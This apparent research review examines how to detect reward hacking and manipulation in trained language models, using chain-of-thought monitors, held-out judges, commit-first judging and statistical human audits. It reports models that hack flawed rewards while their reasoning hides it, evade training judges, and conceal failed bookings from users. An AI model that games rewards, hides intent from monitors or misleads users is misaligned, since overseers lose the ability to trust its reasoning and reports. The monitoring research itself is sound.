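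The researchers trained three open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, on three tasks each. For every task, they trained one version of each model with a reward that matched the instructions and another with a flawed reward that favoured something else. They could label the outputs by counting words, comparing scores or running tests.

| Task | Instruction | What the flawed reward favoured | Hack rate with flawed reward | Hack rate in controls |
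|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0% |
| Judging | Judge two responses fairly | Preferring Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude | 93–100% | 0% |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67% | 11–15% |

The average hack rate was 0.87 with the flawed reward and 0.05 in the controls. The monitor, GPT-5.6-luna, received the task and the chain of thought but not the answer, and was prompted to classify whether the model was pursuing the stated goal. It flagged only 18% of the hacking outputs.

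On the length task, some answers were three times longer than the limit, even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. On the judging task, the models rarely mentioned that they preferred one company's responses. In some runs of the coding task, the models drafted their program in the reasoning, so the monitor could check it for mistakes. In other runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitor nothing to check.

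Yan and Hewitt suggest this happens because models mainly reason about what the prompt asks, while training changes what they produce. On the length task, they also removed the word limit from the prompt so that the reward no longer contradicted an instruction. The reasoning was about as uninformative as before, except that gpt-oss-120b's reasoning revealed more because it listed many topics to cover.

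In these results, visibility stayed low as hacking increased, rather than falling from a high level as the paper's title suggests. Before training there were few hacks for a monitor to find, so there is no obvious high starting point for comparison.

The coding reward was also artificial because it gave no credit to a program that passed every test, and so favoured broken code. A real test suite with gaps would reward correct programs too, so training on it would encourage faulty ones less. The length and judging rewards are similarly crude, but people do sometimes prefer longer answers or familiar sources, so a milder version of either could occur in ordinary preference data.

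### The monitorability metric

Sensitivity alone is a poor measure of a monitor, since one that flags everything catches every hack. Yan and Hewitt therefore use a metric from earlier work by Guan and colleagues that also rewards specificity:

$$M = \min\left(1, \frac{\mathrm{Se}}{R}\right) \times \sqrt{\mathrm{Sp}_{\text{flawed}} \times \mathrm{Sp}_{\text{control}}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Se}$ is the share of the flawed-reward model's hacks that the monitor flags. One specificity is the share of that model's non-hacking outputs that the monitor does not flag, and the other is the share of all the control model's outputs that it does not flag. $R$ is the share of hacks attributed to the flawed reward, calculated as the difference between the two models' hack rates divided by the flawed-reward model's rate. On the coding task, gpt-oss-20b hacked 67% of the time with the flawed reward and 15% without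 it, so $R$ is $0.52/0.67$, or about 78%. A monitor that flags 78% of the hacks gets the maximum sensitivity score.

The metric runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.13, and the highest value for any model and task was 0.31. These low scores mostly reflect missed hacks. The metric can understate how useful a monitor's flags are. When $R$ is 1, a monitor that flagged half of all outputs at random would score 0.25, while one that caught 18% of hacks and never raised a false alarm would score only 0.18, although its flags would be far more useful.

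Dividing by $R$ can also overstate the monitor's detection rate for hacks that the flawed reward caused. It assumes that the monitor flagged those hacks first, when it may have flagged some that would have happened anyway. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the adjusted sensitivity is an upper bound on the detection rate for behaviour that an intervention caused, and derives a matching lower bound. If the monitor in the coding example caught 30% of all hacks, its detection rate for those caused by the flawed reward could be between 10% and 39%.

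The two bounds coincide if the control model never hacks, which was the case on the length and judging tasks. The proof covers only changes to the prompt of a single model, so applying it to two separately trained models is an extension. The choice of bound can determine whether a score rises or falls. When Fu and colleagues trained one small model to explain its reasoning more openly, its score on one task rose by 12.45 points using the upper bound and fell by 6.22 using the lower.

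### Stronger monitors and more explicit reasoning

Using a more capable monitor raised the average score only slightly, from 0.04 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.13 with GPT-5.6-luna. All of the gain came from the length and coding tasks, where the stronger monitor detected long lists of planned topics or mistakes in a drafted program. It did not find more hacks on the judging task because the reasoning rarely contained any evidence of them.

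Another of Yan and Hewitt's experiments shows that reasoning can lead to a hack without making it obvious. They gave the hacking models' chains of thought to the original, untrained models, which then wrote the answers. On the length task, these answers exceeded the word limit 85% to 93% of the time, although the researchers had chosen limits that only about a tenth of the untrained models' ordinary answers exceeded. The reasoning lengthened the answers by listing many topics, which a monitor looking for a stated intention to break the limit could easily miss.

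Yan and Hewitt then tried to make the reasoning more explicit, using only information a developer would have. During a first training run, they stored answers and rewards for 50 questions. They picked the five questions with the most varied rewards and asked a language model to propose eight descriptions of what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. For one coding model, this method revealed that the reward was effectively the reverse of the stated goal.

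They then restarted training from the original model and put the description into the prompt for half of the sampled answers. The updates treated all the answers as replies to the ordinary prompt, so the model learned to mention what the reward favoured even when the prompt contained no description. Some of its reasoning was very direct, such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor caught 85% of hacks, up from 18%, and the average score on the metric rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

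This method made hacking more visible but hardly reduced it, with the average hack rate falling only from 0.87 to 0.79. It also caused false alarms. On the judging task, the correct reward was described as favouring a near tie "regardless of response quality". This sounded like a departure from fair judging, so the monitor flagged reasoning from properly trained models. A description of the reward may be more useful to developers than the second training run, since they can fix the reward if they read that it favours broken programs.

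### Pressure on the monitor or a flawed reward

The two experiments show different reasons why a monitor may find little evidence of hacking. In one, training penalises text that the monitor flags as suspicious. In the other, ordinary training on a flawed reward changes the model's behaviour but does not reward it for mentioning the change. Keeping the monitor out of training prevents the first problem but not the second.

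Optimising against a monitor tends to lower the flag rate, but when the reward is flawed, the rate may never have been high. On Yan and Hewitt's judging task, hacking rose to at least 93% while the monitorability scores ended between 0.01 and 0.04, so the flag rate probably barely moved, and a developer watching only for a suspicious drop would not have seen one.

Training a comparison model without the monitor's penalty helps to separate the causes. If the monitor finds as little evidence in that model's confirmed hacks as in those of the penalised models, the penalty cannot be the main explanation. Zhou and Tao's unmonitored run hacked almost all the time with a median score of 1, so the penalty is a reasonable explanation for the zero medians in the other hacking runs.

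According to Zhou and Tao, other researchers have found that supervising only a model's outputs can still make its chain of thought less revealing, even on tasks outside that training. The same model writes both the reply and the chain of thought, so a company that penalises manipulative replies may affect the chain of thought without scoring it. Developers can also score the chain of thought by accident, as Anthropic did, and OpenAI researchers have studied the consequences of the same mistake.

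Ordinary reinforcement learning does not always make reasoning less informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, mainly on whether their answers were correct. They used a similar metric, the product of sensitivity and specificity. Within the first 300 steps, its average across the two models reached a peak 0.06 to 0.17 above its starting point, depending on the training data. Between steps 300 and 800, it changed by a further −0.04 to +0.09. The early figures use the best checkpoint for each kind of data, so they somewhat overstate the early gains.

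These results are compatible with Yan and Hewitt's. Xiong and colleagues mostly tested whether the reasoning revealed the influence of a hint in the prompt, and a model that discusses its prompt will often mention such a hint. A preference learned from thousands of rewards is not in the prompt, so a model can discuss its prompt without mentioning that preference.

### Applying this to manipulation

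The warning about low monitor scores, though not the percentages, also applies to manipulation, because the argument does not depend on the hidden behaviour being a programming shortcut. Manipulation has no equivalent of the hidden test, because whether a reply is manipulative depends on its context.

Using the chain of thought to help label the reply makes the label depend on the evidence under test. In the scoring rules of *CogManip*, for example, a moderate manipulation score describes a strategy that the model plans in its visible thoughts and then carries out in its reply. This is reasonable for detecting intent, but if training made the thoughts less revealing, the score could fall even though the replies stayed the same.

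Experimenters can establish part of the truth by assigning the behaviour themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), they knew which versions of a shopping assistant were told to promote sponsored products. Only 35.1% of participants noticed the steering when they had explicit warnings and prominent labels, and 9.5% noticed it when the assistant was told to hide it. Knowing the instructions does not identify which individual replies were manipulative. Instructed steering may also leave clearer traces in the reasoning than steering learned from rewards, because the instruction is in the prompt.

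The booking assistant allows a closer equivalent of Yan and Hewitt's paired models. A company could train one assistant on user ratings and another on a reward that checks the tool's log and penalises undisclosed errors. It could use the log to identify replies that concealed a failed booking, then test how many of them a monitor detects from the reasoning. It could also generate a description of the rating-based reward, which might reveal that users give higher ratings when they aren't told about errors. Real ratings are noisier than word counts, so the description might be less accurate. The log also would not show whether a remark about the weather was sincere advice.

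Chain-of-thought monitoring may also work less well for manipulation than for code. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models found it harder to evade monitors when the task required computation in the chain of thought. A model can discourage a customer in one sentence with very little computation, so its reasoning need not mention it. Of Yan and Hewitt's three tasks, the judging task is probably the closest to manipulation, since the model presents a biased preference as a fair assessment. That task also had the lowest average monitorability.

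Researchers can still measure some properties of the reasoning without knowing the truth about the reply. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model rate the reasoning's legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). If an assistant recommends a hotel for no reason that appears in its chain of thought, low coverage would be a useful warning. But the overlong answers in Yan and Hewitt's experiment might well pass this check, since untrained models could reproduce the excess length from the reasoning alone. Emmons and colleagues present their measure as a complement to stress tests with deliberately evasive models.

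## Held-out detectors and how independent they are

The booking company can check its training judge by scoring the same replies with a held-out detector, one that had no influence on training. If the judge's flag rate falls but the held-out detector's does not, evasion is the likelier explanation. If both fall, either the assistant manipulates less or both detectors miss the same kinds of manipulation.

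A real reduction in manipulation should lower the held-out detector's flag rate by an amount that depends on that detector's error rates. For example, a detector that catches 60% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag 16.0% of replies at the early checkpoint, where 20% are manipulative. Its flag rate would fall to about 7.8% if the share of manipulative replies really dropped to 5%, but would stay at 16.0% if the evasion affected only the training judge. The training judge's flag rate falls from 17.6% to 5.9% in both cases.

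*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind, in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same responses every 20 training steps. The paper treats a growing gap between the two scores as the sign of reward hacking, because a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove that growth. This holds if the bias is a constant number of points, but if the detectors differ in sensitivity, the gap can grow without any hacking. In the booking example, the held-out rate starts 1.6 points below the training judge's. It ends 1.9 points above it after a real reduction and about 10 points above it after evasion. A developer therefore needs a rough idea of both detectors' error rates before interpreting a small gap.

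### What independence requires

A held-out detector can make the same errors as the training detector even if it is kept out of the reward, the filtering, the prompts and the choice of checkpoint. It should also come from a different model family and have its own description of what to look for, because two unrelated models with the same incomplete instructions will overlook the same things.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested both precautions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using a judge model to check each response against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). A held-out panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the same responses against the same rubric.

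When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Results on a separate medical benchmark supported the panel's verdict. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the model's score on that benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

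But the panel missed a problem caused by the rubric. Even with the stronger training judge, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Most of the gains were on criteria that reward a response for including something, and the judges without the rubric found the trained model's responses less accurate, less concise and less relevant. So if the booking company instructs two detectors to look for false claims of success, both will pass the question about the weather, whichever companies built them.

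Some researchers already guard against this. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that the gains remained when two judges that did not use the rubric re-scored the trained system's answers. One of these judges came from a different model family than the training judge.

A different kind of evidence is better still. In programming, hidden tests provide it by running the code instead of reading it. The booking company could count customers who contact support about a reservation that does not exist. That count misses everyone whom the assistant talked out of booking, but this fault has little to do with the wording that fools a judge.

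### How often two detectors miss the same output

Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shares of manipulative outputs that two detectors miss, and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

If each detector misses 20%, together they miss 4% when their misses are unrelated and 13.6% when the correlation is 0.6.

Those figures describe outputs before training. Training against one detector favours the outputs it misses, and a detector with correlated misses is more likely to miss those too. At a correlation of 0.6, the held-out detector misses $0.136/0.2 = 68\%$ of the outputs that the training detector misses. Suppose training moves all of the booking assistant's manipulation into forms the training detector misses, while the true rate stays at 20%. A held-out detector that started with 80% sensitivity and 2% false alarms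 would see its flag rate fall from 17.6% to 8.0%. If its misses were unrelated to the training detector's, its flag rate would stay at 17.6%. A partial fall in the held-out rate is therefore weak evidence that manipulation has fallen at all.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found held-out judges moving in the wrong direction together. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key and trained on the ones it accepted. The answer format suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20%. After training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but accuracy had not improved. Other judges, which had no role in training, also accepted more of the wrong answers:

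| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

A developer relying on any of the three held-out judges would have concluded that the model was improving. The errors of the judges in the last row were moderately correlated, with pairwise correlations from 0.29 to 0.38. If those judges had erred independently, all three would have accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards. By the end of training, each judge's error rate was so high that most of their joint errors would have occurred even if their errors had been uncorrelated.

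Zhou also rewarded the model only when all three judges accepted its answer. The held-out judge, Qwen3-14B, then accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. It belongs to the same family as the trained model and one of the three judges, so this does not test an unrelated detector.

The effect was much smaller when the model was allowed to reason and got most answers right. It also varied by chance between runs. When Gemma-3-12B was both model and judge, two of five runs showed no inflation. Although the task was arithmetic, Zhou's explanation is that a judge without the answer scores how plausible a reply looks. This may also apply to manipulation, since manipulative replies usually look plausible too.

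### Estimating what both judges missed

In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) show that two capable judges can flag similar numbers of conversations but disagree about which ones. They generated 120 conversations between GPT-5.5 and a simulated user who tried to draw out deception. Judges scored each conversation on ten criteria, including misleading omissions and fabricated evidence. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, passed 82% of the conversations, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 80%. But of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on only 10 and disagreed on the other 26. Opus more often flagged small concessions under pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged plain factual errors.

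These figures imply that GPT-5.5 flagged 22 conversations and Opus 24. The kappa is about 0.30, similar to that of the human annotators who judged conversations between AI agents without further context.

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population from two incomplete samples, and it can be applied here. GPT-5.5 flagged 10 of the 24 conversations that Opus flagged, or 42%. If it catches 42% of all deceptive conversations, its 22 flags imply a total of

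$$\frac{22 \times 24}{10} \approx 53.$$

That is 17 more than the two judges found between them, and it would put the true rate at 44% instead of about 20%.

The calculation assumes that every flag is correct. If the ten shared flags are correct but half of the unshared flags are false alarms, the judges have 16 and 17 correct flags, and the estimate drops to 27. If all the unshared flags are false alarms, it drops to ten. Many of the flags were probably borderline, because the GPT-5.5 judge passed about 80% of the conversations when told to flag any plausible evidence and over 90% when told to flag only clear cases.

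Capture–recapture also assumes that the judges' misses are unrelated. Suppose two judges with no false alarms each miss 20 of 100 deceptive conversations, and their misses have a correlation of 0.6. On average, both judges flag 73.6 conversations, at least one flags 86.4, and both miss 13.6. The estimated total is $80 \times 80/73.6 \approx 87$, which accounts for less than one of the 13.6 that both missed. If training pushes manipulation into forms that neither judge flags, the estimate falls along with the flag rates. The estimate is more useful as a warning that two judges with similar totals may be catching different things than as a measure of the true rate.

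A judge may also treat its own model's conversations differently. When Opus 4.7 was the system under test, GPT-5.5 flagged 43 of 120 conversations and Opus itself flagged 4. Opus may be lenient towards itself, or GPT-5.5 may be too strict. A third judge, Grok-4.3, passed 99% of the same conversations, but it passed nearly everything. To be safe, a held-out judge should come from a different model family from both the assistant and the training judge.

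Finally, Fogliato and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with new conversations from the same scenarios, and the share that passed ranged from 82% to 87%. In a test of this size, a difference of a few points in the held-out rate may be due to chance.

### Detectors on unfamiliar outputs

Even if no model has been trained against a held-out detector, the detector may have been built and tested on text unlike the trained model's outputs. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured how well a simple activation probe transferred between eleven datasets of rule-breaking and unsafe text. Its AUROC averaged 0.849 on datasets used to calibrate it and 0.728 on a dataset left out. When they left out all the safety datasets or all the compliance ones, its performance on the missing kind fell to about chance. A model based only on word frequencies matched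 the probe's 0.728 average, though not its score on every dataset. Detectors that depend on vocabulary are a poor safeguard against evasion, because training can easily change a model's wording.

Thresholds carried over less well than rankings. Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, ranked compliance cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but its F1 score at its default threshold was only 0.158. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised F1 to 0.804. The low initial F1 despite good ranking suggests that the classifier flagged very little. A developer using it as shipped might see almost no flags before or after training and mistake this for good behaviour.

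Sadhu and colleagues also found that the rule detectors were supposed to apply had little effect on their verdicts. Deleting the rule or replacing it with another left accuracy unchanged. One classifier cited the relevant clause correctly at least 91% of the time, yet its verdicts barely changed when the researchers swapped the clause for one that permitted the conduct.

A manipulation detector could ignore the tool's log in the same way. The booking company can test for this by running its held-out detector twice on the same remark about the weather, once with a log that contains an error and once with a log of a successful search. If the verdict does not change, the detector is using only the remark and cannot distinguish steering from advice, and adding a second detector with the same weakness would not help.

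Sensitivity can also fall because a model misbehaves on different tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained these versions and the original model on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They measured hacking with tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so no honest solution can pass.

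Three Claude models served as monitors. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 2% of honest solutions written before the reward-hacking training, then applied it to hacks that the trained models learned afterwards. On short programming problems, the monitors caught most hacks, but when the smallest monitor, Haiku 4.5, could not see the reasoning, it caught 86% of the original model's hacks and only 61% of the constitution-trained models' hacks. On bug fixes in real software, all three monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' hacks than of the original model's.

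This resembles evasion, but the reward for hacking did not involve the monitors. The difference mostly disappeared when Khursheed and colleagues restricted the bug-fix comparison to the 70 tasks on which every model had hacked. The constitution-trained models had hacked more on tasks where hacks are hard to recognise, but they hid their hacks no better than the other models did on the same task. One monitor, Sonnet 4.6, was not strictly held out because it had supplied the reward for following the constitution in an earlier stage, but the other two monitors showed the same pattern.

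A developer who finds that a held-out detector has become less sensitive should therefore compare the same kinds of conversation before and after training. If the booking assistant now misleads people mainly about insurance terms, which are harder to check than a failed booking, the detector will catch a smaller share of cases even though the assistant's methods have not changed.

### Judges that answer first

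Zhou greatly reduced the judges' shared errors with commit-first judging, in which the judge writes down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of wrong answers under this method, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer but didn't have to commit to one first. A judge that commits first makes errors when it cannot solve the problem itself, and these errors depend much less on how convincing the model's answer is.

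Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested this defence on small Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for twelve rounds, and the two with the best combined score from visible tests and a judge seeded the next round. The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, at first in a standard configuration from a widely used evaluation package. On two of the four tasks, the generator wrote correct code from the start, so there was nothing to exploit. For the other two, the table gives the number of programs, out of 96 in each of two runs, that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 while failing hidden tests:

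| Task | Standard judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, the standard judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Commit-first judging eliminated this problem on the interval task but made it worse on durations, because the judge's own solution was wrong and the judge accepted programs with the same mistake.

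The success on intervals may be partly luck. When Gozel separately asked Opus to solve that task three times, it succeeded once. The smaller Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and only 4 of 96 programs from the search fooled it, even under standard judging. A more capable model is therefore not always the better held-out judge, and a developer can check with little effort by having each candidate judge do the task. The experiment is very small, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

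Commit-first judging needs an answer to compare, and Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work. For the booking assistant, before seeing the reply, a judge could read the customer's request and the tool's log and list what an honest reply would have to disclose. Smooth wording should then have less effect on its verdict. But if the judge leaves failed searches off its lists, it will pass every reply that hides one.

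### A new detector or a new environment

Running a held-out detector on conversations like those in training shows whether the assistant evades the judge there. Testing how the assistant behaves elsewhere requires a held-out environment, which is a set of situations not used in training.

In the 2026 workshop paper *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding measured manipulation by six frontier models in settings such as bargaining, debate and sales. Their fixed scoring rules compared what a model said with known facts, such as a car's real mileage, or with what the model then did. They ranked the models by manipulation rate in each of five environments, and one model ranked highest in debate and lowest in sales. Across the ten pairs of environments, the correlation between rankings averaged 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, and four of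 the correlations were negative.

Each correlation is very imprecise because it rests on only six models, and differences between companies' models may not resemble differences between checkpoints of one model. Even so, the results give a developer no reason to assume that a reduction in one setting will also occur in another.

The difficulty of succeeding honestly contributed most to manipulation when models could misstate a fact, while instructions and incentives mattered more when models could misrepresent what they were about to do. A test of the booking assistant should therefore include both false statements about availability and promises it does not keep, such as an offer to try the search again later.

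If the held-out detector's flag rate falls in training-like conversations but not in new settings, the reduction may be real but narrow. If the training judge's flag rate falls in every setting while the held-out detector's falls in none, the assistant has probably learned to evade the training judge across settings.

### Why repeated use wears out a held-out detector

Each time a developer acts on a held-out detector's results, the detector influences the model a little. Selection alone can make a detector's results much less reliable. In Zhou's experiment, which involved no training, a small model wrote 16 programs for each coding problem and a judge selected the one it rated highest. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points higher than the true success rate. With 16, it was 59 points higher, although the true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

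Some of this error is due to chance. Suppose that ten checkpoints would all have a flag rate of 5.9% in the long run, and the held-out detector scores 1,000 replies from each. The lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 4.8% on average. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh replies corrects this error, but it doesn't correct the error that can arise when checkpoints manipulate in different ways. The checkpoint with the fewest flags may be the one whose methods the detector misses, and the detector will miss them in the fresh replies too.

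Using a held-out detector to decide when to stop training has the same effect. A developer who follows the schedule in *Rubric Dropout* and stops when the two judges' scores diverge has used the held-out judge to choose the checkpoint, and needs another held-out judge for the final measurement.

A held-out detector also becomes less reliable when the company reads the replies it flags and uses them to change training. If it flags remarks about the weather and the company adds training examples that discourage them, customers benefit. But the remaining manipulation is more likely to be the kind the detector misses, so its next measurement will underestimate how much is left.

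A developer can slow this down by tracking progress with one held-out detector and keeping another in reserve for the final checkpoint. If a bad result from the reserve detector leads to more training, that detector is no longer held out, and the next version needs a new one. Finding replacements gets harder each time, since most of the capable detectors come from a few model families, and someone has to check each new one against human labels.

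## Human audits of unflagged outputs

Held-out detectors can miss the same manipulative replies as the training judge, so at some point people have to read the replies themselves. Reading only the flagged ones measures the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, but not how many manipulative replies it missed. In the booking example, precision is almost the same after a real reduction as under evasion.

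In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove, for legal discovery, that labels on the selected documents alone cannot give a useful upper limit on how many relevant documents were missed. In legal discovery, software selects the documents that lawyers will read, and the rest may never be read. The labels on the selected documents would be the same if every excluded document were relevant, so a limit that holds whatever the excluded documents contain has to allow for that case. Similarly, if a judge flags 5.9% of replies and only those are checked, the limit on missed manipulation would be 94.1% of all replies.

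Having people label unflagged replies removes this problem. Reviewers who read 100 of them, chosen at random, should find about 1 manipulative reply if the reduction is real and about 17 if the assistant is evading the judge. If the company concludes evasion when reviewers find six or more, and the reviewers make no mistakes, it will be wrong in fewer than one audit in a thousand in either case. A count close to six would be unlikely in both cases and would suggest a mix of real reduction and evasion.

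### Running the audit

For the booking company, an audit could go as follows:

1. Before anyone reads a reply, the company writes down what counts as manipulation, including how to treat hard cases such as the remark about the weather. The definition stays the same for every checkpoint.
2. It runs each checkpoint on the same kinds of conversation and draws replies at random from those that the judge passed. It also draws a sample of flagged replies.
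3. It shuffles all the replies together and hides from the reviewers which checkpoint wrote each one and how the judge scored it.
4. Two people label each reply independently, with "can't tell" as an option. They then discuss their disagreements, and the company reports how often they disagreed.
5. It weights the results by the number of flagged and unflagged replies at each checkpoint.
6. It reports an interval for each estimate.

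The weighting matters because the reviewers read flagged replies far more often than they occur. Call the share of unflagged replies that are manipulative the missed share. If $f$ is the flag rate, the estimated true rate is

$$\hat\theta = f \times \text{precision} + (1-f) \times \text{missed share}.$$

Suppose reviewers read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies from the later checkpoint, and find that 73 of the flagged and 17 of the unflagged replies are manipulative. Weighting each rate by its group's share of all replies gives an estimate of $0.059 \times 0.73 + 0.941 \times 0.17 = 20.3\%$, close to the true 20% under evasion. Dividing the 90 manipulative replies by the 200 reviewed would give 45%, because flagged replies make up half of the sample but only 5.9% of all replies.

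If auditors find 17 manipulative replies among 100 unflagged ones, the 95% Wilson interval for the missed share is 10.9% to 25.5%. If they find one, the interval is 0.2% to 5.4%. A hundred replies are therefore enough to tell these two scenarios apart, but not to measure a small missed share precisely.

### When reviewers find nothing

A clean sample does not mean that the judge missed nothing. If the missed share is $m$, the chance that $n$ random unflagged replies are all harmless is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $m$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

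$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the number of clean reviews needed for several limits. They also give the number for ten selection rules at once, which here can stand for ten checkpoints, so that all ten limits hold together with 95% confidence:

| Limit on the missed share | Clean reviews for one checkpoint | Clean reviews for each of ten checkpoints |
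|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 |
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 2% | 149 | 263 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,058 |

Finding even one positive case in the sample considerably raises the upper limit on how many were missed. In a worked example, software excludes 70,000 of 100,000 sentences, and reviewers read 300 of the excluded ones. If they find no relevant sentences, the software has missed at most 853, at 97.5% confidence. Finding one raises the limit to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668. A developer who wants to certify a missed share below 1% should therefore plan for more than 299 reviews, because a good assistant may still produce one or two manipulative replies in a sample of that size.

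When manipulation is rare, a detector can miss much of it even if an audit sets a low upper limit on the share of replies that are missed cases. Suppose 1% of all replies are manipulative and the audit shows that missed cases make up at most 0.5% of all replies. The detector could still be missing half of the manipulation. To estimate its sensitivity, developers need labels for both flagged and unflagged replies.

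There is a limit to how much reviewers can reduce this work by choosing which replies to read. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower bound that applies even if reviewers choose each reply based on the earlier ones. It covers audits that offer 95% confidence whatever the unflagged replies contain, and that succeed at least 90% of the time when none of those replies is manipulative. To rule out a missed share of 1%, reviewers in such an audit must read at least 85 unflagged replies on average. The simple method needs about 300, so a better one could save at most about 70% of the labels.

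Restricting the sample to unflagged replies saves few labels in the booking example, because 94% of replies are unflagged. A random sample of all replies needs only about 6% more labels to give the same limit after a clean audit, and auditors can draw it without access to the judge's verdicts. The restriction would save many more labels if the detector flagged most replies.

All these limits assume that the company fixed the checkpoint, the detector's threshold and the rules of the audit before it saw the labels. If it retrains the assistant on the manipulative replies that reviewers found, it needs a fresh sample to audit the next checkpoint.

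### Sampling for rare cases

If 0.1% of unflagged replies are manipulative, reviewers would have to read about a thousand to find each manipulative one. Stratified sampling can reduce that number by dividing the unflagged replies into groups and taking more from the groups where manipulation seems more likely.

Suppose a tenth of the unflagged replies scored just below the judge's threshold. Reviewers read 200 of these near-misses and find 20 manipulative ones. They also read 200 of the lower-scoring replies and find 2. Weighting each group's rate by its size gives a missed share of

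$$0.1 \times 10\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 1.9\%.$$

Without the weights, 22 cases in 400 replies would suggest 5.5%, almost three times too much.

The estimate stays unbiased even if the score that defines the groups is inaccurate, because reviewers draw at random within each group and weight each group's result by the group's size (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*). Choi, Kuai and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by how confident the model said it was. The model was right 80.5% of the time, and the simulated auditors had 200 labels. The typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when every group received the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when each group received labels in proportion to its size. A plain random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so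 dividing the labels equally was worse than not using groups.

Choi and colleagues also asked whether the human labels would be better used to calibrate a judge. They tested 56 pairings of a judge with a model on these questions, assuming that the judge's verdicts were free and unlimited. Calibrating a judge required fewer human labels than random auditing in only 6 pairings, and in none on a second test that included images. Like Lee and colleagues' results on Chatbot Arena, this favours having people read replies directly unless the judge is very good.

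Importance sampling goes further than groups and gives each reply its own chance of selection, which is usually higher for more suspicious replies. The estimate then corrects for those chances:

$$\hat m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\frac{1/N}{q_i}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of unflagged replies, $q_i$ is the probability of choosing reply $i$ on each draw, and $z_i$ is 1 if reviewers find it manipulative and 0 otherwise. Each manipulative reply is weighted in inverse proportion to its probability of being chosen, so one that was ten times more likely than average to be chosen counts as a tenth of a case.

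Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined stratified and importance sampling to estimate how often classifiers make mistakes. For a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong on 1% of images, choosing 100 labels this way cut the estimate's mean squared error about ninefold compared with random sampling. The gains they discuss for other public datasets were smaller, between 1.4 and 2.2 times. They guided the sampling with scores such as the classifier's own uncertainty, and the method works well only if the scores are higher where the errors are. On breast cancer data with a poorly matched score, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling, though stratifying as well corrected this. They warn that a severe enough mismatch can make the combined method fail too.

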